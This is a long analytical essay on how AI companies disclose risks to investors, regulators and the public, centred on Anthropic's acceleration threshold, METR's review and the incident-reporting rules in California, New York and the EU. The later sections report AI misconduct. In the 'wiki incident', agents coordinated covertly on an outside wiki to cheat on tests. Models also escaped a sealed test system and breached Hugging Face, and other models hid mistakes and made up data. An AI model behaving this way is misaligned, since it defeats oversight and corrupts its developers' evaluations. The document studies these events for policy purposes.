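| Misalignment: AI acting against human goals or values | 2% | 0.2% | No |
| Developers racing at the expense of safety | 0% | 0.9% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0% | Yes |

Across all the risks, expected severity had no clear relationship with how many companies acknowledged a risk (correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). Companies did somewhat better on risks to their own industry, but where the experts considered an industry extremely vulnerable to a risk, companies in that industry still failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

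Some of these omissions are easy to understand. Few companies would volunteer that they are becoming too powerful or cutting corners to beat a rival. The expert ratings are forecasts, and a company may honestly disagree with them.

Eleven of the 13 largest companies that build general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment. The misalignment figure probably understates what these companies have published, because the researchers excluded system cards and other documents about individual models, where developers would be most likely to discuss it. The figure is better evidence that safety findings don't reach company-level documents, as Partnership on AI also found.

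The study also found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported measures to reduce AI risks, slightly more than the 68 that acknowledged a risk. The companies rarely said which risk a measure was for. A bank might describe its AI ethics committee in detail without saying whether the committee had ever considered unfair lending.

### Whether investor documents should cover harm to others

Readers of these results disagree about whether company reports should include the missing harms. US securities law uses financial materiality, which depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. Double materiality adds impact materiality, under which companies also report their significant effects on other people.

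Defenders of financial materiality argue that harm to others usually ends up in a company's filings anyway, because it leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Strauss and colleagues think AI disclosure should start from financial materiality. Investors, courts and company boards already know how to judge an effect on operations, customers or earnings, whereas a threshold for an AI model's abstract capabilities can be arbitrary. The Supreme Court has also long worried that companies will bury investors in trivia if the materiality test is too broad.

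The incident data partly support the defenders' argument that harms end up affecting the company. Discrimination and toxic content were mostly missing from filings before 2024 and now mostly appear in them. Coverage of harms to society has not grown in the same way, even though the databases record about as many of them as of incidents involving false or misleading information. If these harms do affect the company, they have not yet done so in a way that its lawyers thought worth disclosing.

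Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that financial materiality is not a sufficient standard for deciding what companies should disclose about AI risks. An obvious objection is that company filings are the wrong place to report harm to people other than investors. The SEC exists to protect investors, and other harms are the responsibility of AI regulators, who can inspect a company and order it to change. The researchers respond that regulators often don't publish what they learn. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to authorities but not to the public.

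That answer shows that the public needs a record of these incidents, but the record need not be in an annual report, because a regulator could publish one itself. Enforcement is another reason to prefer a regulator. If a US rule required Alphabet to report its effect on Turkish news outlets and Alphabet didn't, the outlets could not sue under securities law as victims of the harm. After *Macquarie*, even shareholders could not sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission from an annual report. Enforcement would therefore fall mainly to the SEC, whose concern is investors.

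The researchers also propose that public authorities fine companies for causing some of the missing harms, so that filings would cover those harms while keeping the investor's test. The EU can fine very large online platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would have been about $12 billion in 2025, and a realistic chance of such a fine would matter to any investor. Fines work only if the harm breaks a rule, and a change to a search algorithm may not.

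Fines would also produce disclosures that focus on harm to the company. In 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving the safety and limitations of AI systems, the company named only itself as a victim, through liability, lost revenue or a damaged reputation. Investors can use such passages to estimate a loss, but the passages do little to help someone find out whether the product is dangerous.

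Double materiality would not guarantee better coverage. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards already require it, but none of their ten topics specifically addresses AI. Companies that report under these standards have also been less likely to treat harm to affected communities as material than harm to workers or consumers. Each company judges which of its own effects are material, so one that saw nothing wrong with its search algorithm could still omit the algorithm's effects on news outlets.

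## One safety threshold in a risk report, an outside review and a prospectus

A company can describe the same fact differently to different readers, and counts of warnings don't show those differences. Anthropic's disclosures are an unusually clear example. Between August and November 2026, the company used a risk report, a system card and three versions of its prospectus to address whether AI had doubled the pace of its own progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, studied much of the evidence inside the company and published its own answer.

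### The threshold

If a developer's models speed up its research, the next models arrive sooner and may speed it up even more. Safety staff, regulators and customers then have less time to understand each model before its successor is in use. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold meant to give early warning of this acceleration.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In November, Anthropic did not think its newest released model was close to that. The other way concerns the pace of progress and has four conditions:

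- One year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. Anthropic compares its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace it achieved before it had such help.
- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably bring even greater acceleration.
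- Anthropic either observes the doubling or expects it.

Because of the last condition, the company can meet the threshold before any doubling shows up in its data.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. Suppose for simplicity that each contributes half, and that computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Methods must then improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, the pace rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's own range is about four to nine times.

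This helps explain why Anthropic's staff could say in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while the company was unsure whether its progress had even doubled.

### The record from August to November

Anthropic released the earliest of these documents, its *Risk Report* (2026), on August 14. The report covers the period to July 15. Anthropic published a redacted text and let METR, a nonprofit, read a fuller private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes from both. On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), along with a longer assessment of Anthropic's progress. The prospectus wording in the table comes from Zinner, who compared the prospectus's three versions.

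| Date (2026) | Document | What it contained about the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Risk report, public version | AI had sped up progress "by less than a factor of 2" |
| August | Risk report, private version | The central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| October 26 | Prospectus | Anthropic "may not identify a significant acceleration" until after it has happened |
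| November 2 | First amendment | Anthropic had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterward. It "may imminently meet" the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| November 5 | METR's review | Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. It was plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against this |
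| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic did not consider that this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not by what it had observed from current ones. It deleted the sentence about not having designated any current model |

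As Zinner points out, the last two entries can both be true. The system card is about one model, while the amendment is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. But a customer who read only the card would not have known that the company was about to declare the threshold met. By November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

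The amendment gave investors a clear conclusion but little information to check it with. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

### What "less than a factor of 2" left out

The public wording in August matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it also covers any value from no acceleration to 1.99. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

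If the estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure) and its errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true factor is above 2 is about 46%. A reader who took the public wording to mean about 1.5, with the same standard error, would put that chance at only 5%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the real chance was probably somewhat below 46%. This is consistent with most of the researchers' view that the threshold probably hadn't been crossed.

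A judgment that the threshold probably hadn't been crossed doesn't settle what Anthropic should have done. METR calls this an early warning threshold, and an early warning is useful only if people act on it before they are certain. Like the regulator who should delay a release once the chance of danger exceeds 5%, Anthropic could have good reason to take precautions well before a crossing became likely. The company's private statement that a crossing seemed plausible was more relevant to that decision than its public statement that its estimate was below 2.

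A buyer as skeptical as the one in Grossman's apple example would have read "less than a factor of 2" as "only just less than 2," but few people read that way. The wording is at least close to a half-truth in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic gave the reassuring side of the estimate and left out its own doubts. Whether it would be a half-truth in law also depends on whether those doubts were material.

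The omission did not conceal a known danger. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low. Anthropic also volunteered much unflattering information in the same risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a long gap in the company's biological-weapons filters and reports that Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software.

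This candor makes the remaining gaps harder to notice. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for disclosing so much and found the report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it." Readers of the public version could not test that presumption, but METR could for at least one section.

### What METR saw and concluded

METR's November review was part of a much larger project. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and conducted about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

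Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement as "employee-like access". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes measurements from model training, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

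In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is a composite score from many benchmarks, which Anthropic adapted from an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

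It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

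These findings don't directly show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's baseline is the 19 months before the speedup, but the policy also requires a comparison with Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. Brinsa mentions that progress at Anthropic was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, still concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

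### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing text. METR wrote in a notice at the top of the assessment that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table further down lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

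Readers can learn a good deal from this about what is missing. Zinner found "forecasts of metrics for future models" on the list, and Anthropic later relied on this kind of evidence when it decided that it had met the threshold. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for thinking that AI was driving most of the continued speedup are also missing. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of what might slow progress is missing too.

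Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a better reason than most, because if the danger is that AI research goes too fast, publishing ways to speed it up would make the danger worse. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same information is commercially valuable. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, gave both the safety reason and the commercial one in a post quoted by Brinsa, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text would be dangerous to publish and how much is only commercially valuable.

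METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Suppose a reader initially sees a 50% chance that the pace has doubled, and that METR would report a doubling 90% of the time if it had happened. After METR reports one, the reader should be 82% confident if METR would also report a doubling 20% of the time when there was none, but only 60% confident if it would do so 60% of the time. A specialist who could see the evidence could judge which error rate was closer to the truth, but a reader who can't see it has only METR's reputation to go on.

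That is a weak basis for safety standards, as Cotra had argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Auditors in other fields have settled methods for checking a company's claims, but there are none for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. If experts reach their conclusions from private evidence, other researchers can't criticize the reasoning or improve on it.

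METR's previous review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed another part of the August report in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could veto publication altogether, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The deeper access in November gave METR much more to say and Anthropic much more to remove, so the number of redactions is a poor guide to how open a company is.

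### An earlier review that could show its objections

METR had examined Anthropic's claims about automated research before. In its February risk report, Anthropic said there was a "very low" risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate to support it.

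Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. This small error made the result look slightly more reassuring and complete than it was, and only someone with the underlying answers could have caught it.

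METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any major field of research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote an updated version of its review to match, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In that version, METR still did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

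In May, readers could see a specific objection, such as the miscounted answer, and judge how serious it was. METR's conclusion in November was more alarming and its evidence seemed stronger, but readers could examine much less of the reasoning.

### The prospectus as a whole

The passage on the threshold was a tiny part of what investors received. Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*), which would take nearly five hours to read at 240 words a minute.

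Anthropic did include catastrophic risk in its filing. It warned, for example, that as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, it could lose sight of processes that then become difficult for people to understand and control. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and made the problem of aligning AI with human intentions sound fairly ordinary. Chakravorti argues that the filing covers harm to shareholders but gives little attention to harm to everyone else, and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus for the public.

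The criticism is fair as a description, but US securities law required Anthropic to cover only what was financially material.

Anthropic's legal form makes the gap more noticeable. The company describes itself on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. This duty applies to how directors run the company and does not make the risk factors a report on harm to others.

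On November 10, though, anyone who wanted to know whether Anthropic had met its own safety threshold had to look in a securities filing for investors, because the documents for the public were less up to date.

### What each reader could have decided

When the threshold is met, according to Zinner, Anthropic plans to record critical development activity, use AI to watch for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models, and carry out more demanding security and alignment work. Meeting the threshold does not require the company to stop training models. The policy also contains tougher recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

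| Date | Investors | Regulators | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Existing private investors could ask to see the fuller risk report | Could ask for it too, though the public wording gave them little cause | Could see only that Anthropic believed it was below its threshold |
| October 26 | Could begin to value the shares, with a general warning about acceleration | SEC staff could ask whether the acceleration had already happened | Learned little that was new |
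| November 2 | Could ask what meeting the threshold would cost | Could ask what Anthropic would do when it met the threshold | Could press the company to explain why it might be so close |
| November 5 | Could compare Anthropic's wording with an outside estimate | Could request the specific evidence METR listed as missing | Could decide how far to trust METR |
| November 9 | Could easily conclude that the threshold was still some way off | Could do the same | Customers could judge one model, but not the company's pace |
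| November 10 | Had eight days to reduce or cancel an order before Anthropic set the price | Could open an inquiry on the strength of the company's own statement | Could cite that statement when lobbying for new rules |

Regulators and legislators gained the most from METR's notice because they can demand information the public can't see. Mowshowitz endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

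It isn't clear whether the news was good or bad for investors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. An investor could reasonably see a doubled pace as evidence that the plan was working, and pay more for the shares. A member of the public worried about losing control of AI would see it as bad news.

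The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, and Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share that day. The shares rose 17% after they began trading, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), though nothing links that rise to the threshold in particular. When the offering closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering covered 1.127 billion shares, including the extra allotment for the banks. At $83 each, they came to about $93.5 billion, more than the $81.3 billion in early reports.

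Buyers can no longer use the information to decide whether to buy in the offering, but they can sell, or sue if the final prospectus was misleading. Zinner's comparison ends with the November 10 amendment, and Anthropic could still revise the passage again before the registration took effect.

### Why the wording changed

Anthropic made two important changes in 15 days, and they may have had different causes.

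In the first, on November 2, Anthropic replaced a warning that it might recognize an acceleration too late with an admission that this had already happened. Legal liability explains the change much better than new evidence does. The original sentence had the same weakness as the warnings in the Alphabet and Facebook cases, and strict liability for the prospectus gave Anthropic's lawyers and bankers a strong reason to fix it before the sale. New evidence is unlikely to be the reason, since Anthropic had discussed the 2025 speedup in its August risk report and so probably knew before October 26 that it had been slow to notice one.

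Outside review could also have prompted the change. METR finished its work inside the company on October 29, four days before the amendment. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text before publication, so it had probably read a draft by then. A securities lawyer who knew METR was about to publish would have had more reason to check the wording.

The second change, from "may imminently meet" to having met the threshold, is harder to explain. New evidence was arriving. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 in a late-September system card and about 1.7 in another, before METR's figure of 1.9. But Anthropic stated that it had not based its decision on observations of current models. If it relied mainly on forecasts, the relevant new evidence would be a change in those forecasts, which are among the material it removed from METR's assessment.

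According to Cotra, the policy that allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling took effect in July. In August, the company already thought privately that it might have exceeded a factor of 2. It could have decided then, under that policy, that it expected to meet the threshold, and it has not explained what had changed by November.

METR's publication on November 5 is an obvious possible explanation for the amendment. Once an outside group had publicly estimated a doubling, investors might have found it odd to read that Anthropic had designated no current model as exceeding the threshold. METR had also criticized the public risk report for understating the acceleration, and the new wording moved toward METR's position. Still, METR's researchers mostly leaned against the view that the threshold had been crossed by July, and the five-day gap is weak evidence that the publication prompted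 the amendment. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the same time, so both the legal and the outside-review explanations predict a change in early November.

The choice of document is slight evidence for the legal explanation. If Anthropic had simply reached a new safety conclusion, it might have announced it on its policy page or in the system card it issued the day before. Instead, the decision first appeared in the prospectus, which carries the strictest liability. However, US securities rules also restrict what a company can say outside its prospectus while it is selling shares, so Anthropic's lawyers might have preferred to disclose the decision there whatever the reason for it.

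The most likely explanation is that liability determined where and when Anthropic disclosed the decision, while new forecasts, METR's work or both influenced the decision itself. Outsiders can't test this without the forecasts, the drafts Anthropic and METR exchanged, and the company's internal discussions.

The SEC released its comments on SpaceX's prospectus 32 days after that registration took effect. On the same timetable, its comments on Anthropic's prospectus should become public around December 20, 2026. If they show that SEC staff asked Anthropic to rewrite the passage, the legal explanation would become much stronger, but the lack of such a request would weaken it only a little, because Anthropic's own lawyers could have spotted the problem first.

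## What developers must tell regulators, and how unreported events come to light

Anthropic wrote its risk report for the public and its prospectus for investors. Frontier developers also have to report some safety information to governments, which keep most of it confidential. The rules in California, New York and the European Union cover a narrow set of events, and several of the most notable safety failures of 2026 reached the public by other routes.

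### Three sets of rules

California's rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows it closely. The EU's AI Act imposes a general duty to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of a voluntary code, fills in the details.

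| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties began August 2, 2025; enforcement due from August 2, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only to "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations; the code applies only to signatories |
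| Reportable events | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, serious disruption of infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
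| Public | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments at each release; anonymized state report each year from 2027 | Same, with the state report from 2028; also a list of large developers | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Confidential | Incident reports; quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use | Same | Incident reports; full model reports |
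| Redaction | Developer must describe and justify what it removes from public documents, as far as the reason for removal allows | Same | AI Office gets the full model report; developer may remove security and commercial details from the public summary |
| False statements | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith | Same | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests |
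| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, for large developers only | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York softened its law before finalizing it. The original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final amendment, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, brought key definitions into line with California's but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

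Federal law could still override both states' laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws a week before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, and can't repeal a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. In June 2026, the lawyers Pao, Brien and Quinn still treated both laws as obligations that companies should plan for (*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, 2026). Both states would let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own, if the state accepts it as equivalent or stricter.

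A developer that doesn't sign the EU's Code of Practice can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission (2025) has drafted separate guidance on serious incidents, but it covers high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models.

### What the definitions leave out

To count as a critical safety incident in California or New York, an event has to be one of four things:

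1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), causing death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

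A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists a $25.6 million scam among the harms that general-purpose AI has helped cause. Neither state would require a report of it, because the loss is about a fortieth of their $1 billion threshold. Under the EU code, it might count as serious harm to property. Both states also exclude falls in share value, so an event that hurts only the developer's investors is not an incident under their laws.

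Larch would not have to report its failed containment test as an incident, because the escapes hurt nobody and happened during the test. But if Larch is a large developer and ran the test as part of the risk assessment in its safety framework, California requires it to publish a summary of the result when it releases the model. A system card with nothing on containment would then break the law. The vague sentence about "rare cases" might comply, since the law requires only a summary, unless a court found the sentence materially misleading.

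The redaction rule has a similar weakness. A developer that removes a paragraph must describe what kind of information it removed and why, but leaving the subject out of a short summary from the start arguably doesn't count as redaction.

The deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the EU code's starts when it becomes aware that its model was involved. New York's can start as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by putting off a formal finding. But no deadline starts if a company never looks for incidents. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to check media reports, research papers and public incident databases, and to help outsiders report problems.

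The state penalties are small for companies of this size. For a company with Meta's 2025 revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be about $6 billion, or 6,000 times California's maximum for one violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but face no penalty under either state law if they don't.

### What confidentiality gains and costs

A confidential report can give a regulator information that few companies would put in a system card. Under the EU code, a developer must tell the AI Office who suffered harm, how the incident happened, what part the model played and what the company did about it. A root-cause analysis follows. The developer must also record which of this information it doesn't yet have, so the AI Office can see what is missing.

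California's SB 53 requires much less. A report must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The law does not give the state office that receives these reports any specific power to demand test logs.

Investors and the public can't read the reports and usually can't find out that one exists. Both states exempt them from public records laws, so a journalist can't get one through a records request. The annual state reports will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names. Suppose California's first report covers eight developers and lists four incidents. A hospital that uses Larch's model couldn't tell whether Larch had all four or none.

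There are good reasons for this secrecy. A report filed within 72 hours may describe a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed yet, and the California Legislature found that publishing such reports could "compromise the response to an incident". A full model report can also reveal training methods that rivals would like to copy. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, because an honest report does them less harm if customers and plaintiffs can't read it. In Verrecchia's model, companies withhold less as the cost of disclosure falls. If filing a confidential report costs a developer very little, even a $1 million penalty might be enough to make it file.

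But people can't judge how well a regulator responds to reports they can't see. If California's office receives a serious report and does nothing, voters won't know there was a report to act on. Other developers whose models have the same flaw may not hear about it for a year, and customers may keep using a model after both its developer and the state know it has failed.

A regulator can bring out a fact that a company has omitted, as happened with Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car subsidiary. In October 2023, one of Cruise's cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, according to Pao and colleagues. The public learned the full story only after California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a court let key claims proceed after comparing Cruise's public statements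 with the regulatory record. Legal reporting duties did not ensure honesty either. In 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation of the crash.

Pao and colleagues expect mandatory AI reports to become evidence in the same way. But investors would first need to know enough to bring a case, because in US securities fraud suits they generally can't demand a company's internal documents until a judge has decided that their complaint is detailed enough to go ahead. The regulator in Cruise's case acted in public, whereas one that dealt with a report privately would give investors no information on which to base a complaint.

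### The wiki incident

In September 2026, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and used it to help them cheat during tests. OpenAI acknowledged on September 5 that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) puts the number of posts at roughly 18,000 and cites Reuters' finding that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

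The incident doesn't fit well into any of the reporting categories.

| Rule | Closest category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| California | Loss of control | No, because nobody died or suffered an injury |
| California | Deceiving the developer to get around controls or monitoring | Only if the cheating deceived OpenAI and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| New York | The same two | The law was not yet in force |
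| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | Doubtful, since posting on an openly editable site need not involve a break-in |
| EU code | Serious harm to property | Doubtful, since the site was dormant |
| SEC current report | None | OpenAI is private |

California's deception category is the most plausible fit, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the incident met it. The exception for tests would apply only if OpenAI had designed these tests to bring out deception.

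Constantin also concludes that the incident doesn't fit neatly into the EU code, which OpenAI has signed. In a separate case, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test system and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That incident is much closer to the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline.

The reporting rules define most incidents by the harm they cause, which makes sense if the purpose of reporting is to respond to damage. But they can miss an event that matters mainly for what it reveals about a model. Thousands of posts on a dormant site, for example, can be important evidence. If agents can work together on an outside site to cheat during tests, readers have a reason to doubt the test results in system cards.

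OpenAI said it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide on these issues", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It may have told some of them about the wiki before Reuters published its story. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because a confidential report would have left no public sign.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

In the same statement, OpenAI said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. It published the result, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on September 16. The framework sets out which examples of misalignment the company will report, how it will handle disclosure and what each report will include.

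OpenAI also published six reports on model behavior from the previous six months. All six involved unreleased research models or training runs, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, models hid mistakes, made up data and passed messages between training runs.

Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering most of this, and no law clearly required OpenAI to publish it. The framework can therefore reveal facts that journalists and regulators would probably miss. But it is voluntary, and OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so readers can't tell whether the six reports cover every serious case or only those OpenAI was willing to discuss. OpenAI wrote that decisions about AI need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves", but the reports are the company's own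 account of its models.

SB 53 could make a promise like this binding, because it requires large developers to comply with their published safety frameworks or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California's attorney general could enforce OpenAI's reporting rules if the company put them in its framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving them out.

OpenAI is also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). This may be as important as the public reports, since a company can't disclose a problem that its staff never reported.

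### The gap in Anthropic's filters

OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki incident for weeks before it became public. Anthropic, by contrast, did not notice a serious gap in its safeguards for eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors test its models and give feedback on their answers.

About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's coverage of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors did not screen them well enough. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. Without that logging, Anthropic could not have told a week of misuse from a week without any, which helps explain why the gap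 lasted so long.

Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the gap was still open. The report rated the risk as very low and did not consider the contractor platforms. Readers had no way to notice this omission, and Anthropic was not hiding the gap, because it didn't know about it. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk to low.

The gap was probably not a critical safety incident under SB 53, because Anthropic found no resulting harm. The February rating was too low, but the ban on misleading statements doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith. A regulator could still argue that Anthropic should reasonably have checked whether its filters were on.

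The EU code, which Anthropic has signed, is better suited to this kind of failure. Signatories must update their model report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for a model's safety. Anthropic's discovery in April arguably met that test, even though nobody had been harmed. If so, the AI Office would have received an update, though the public might not have seen it.

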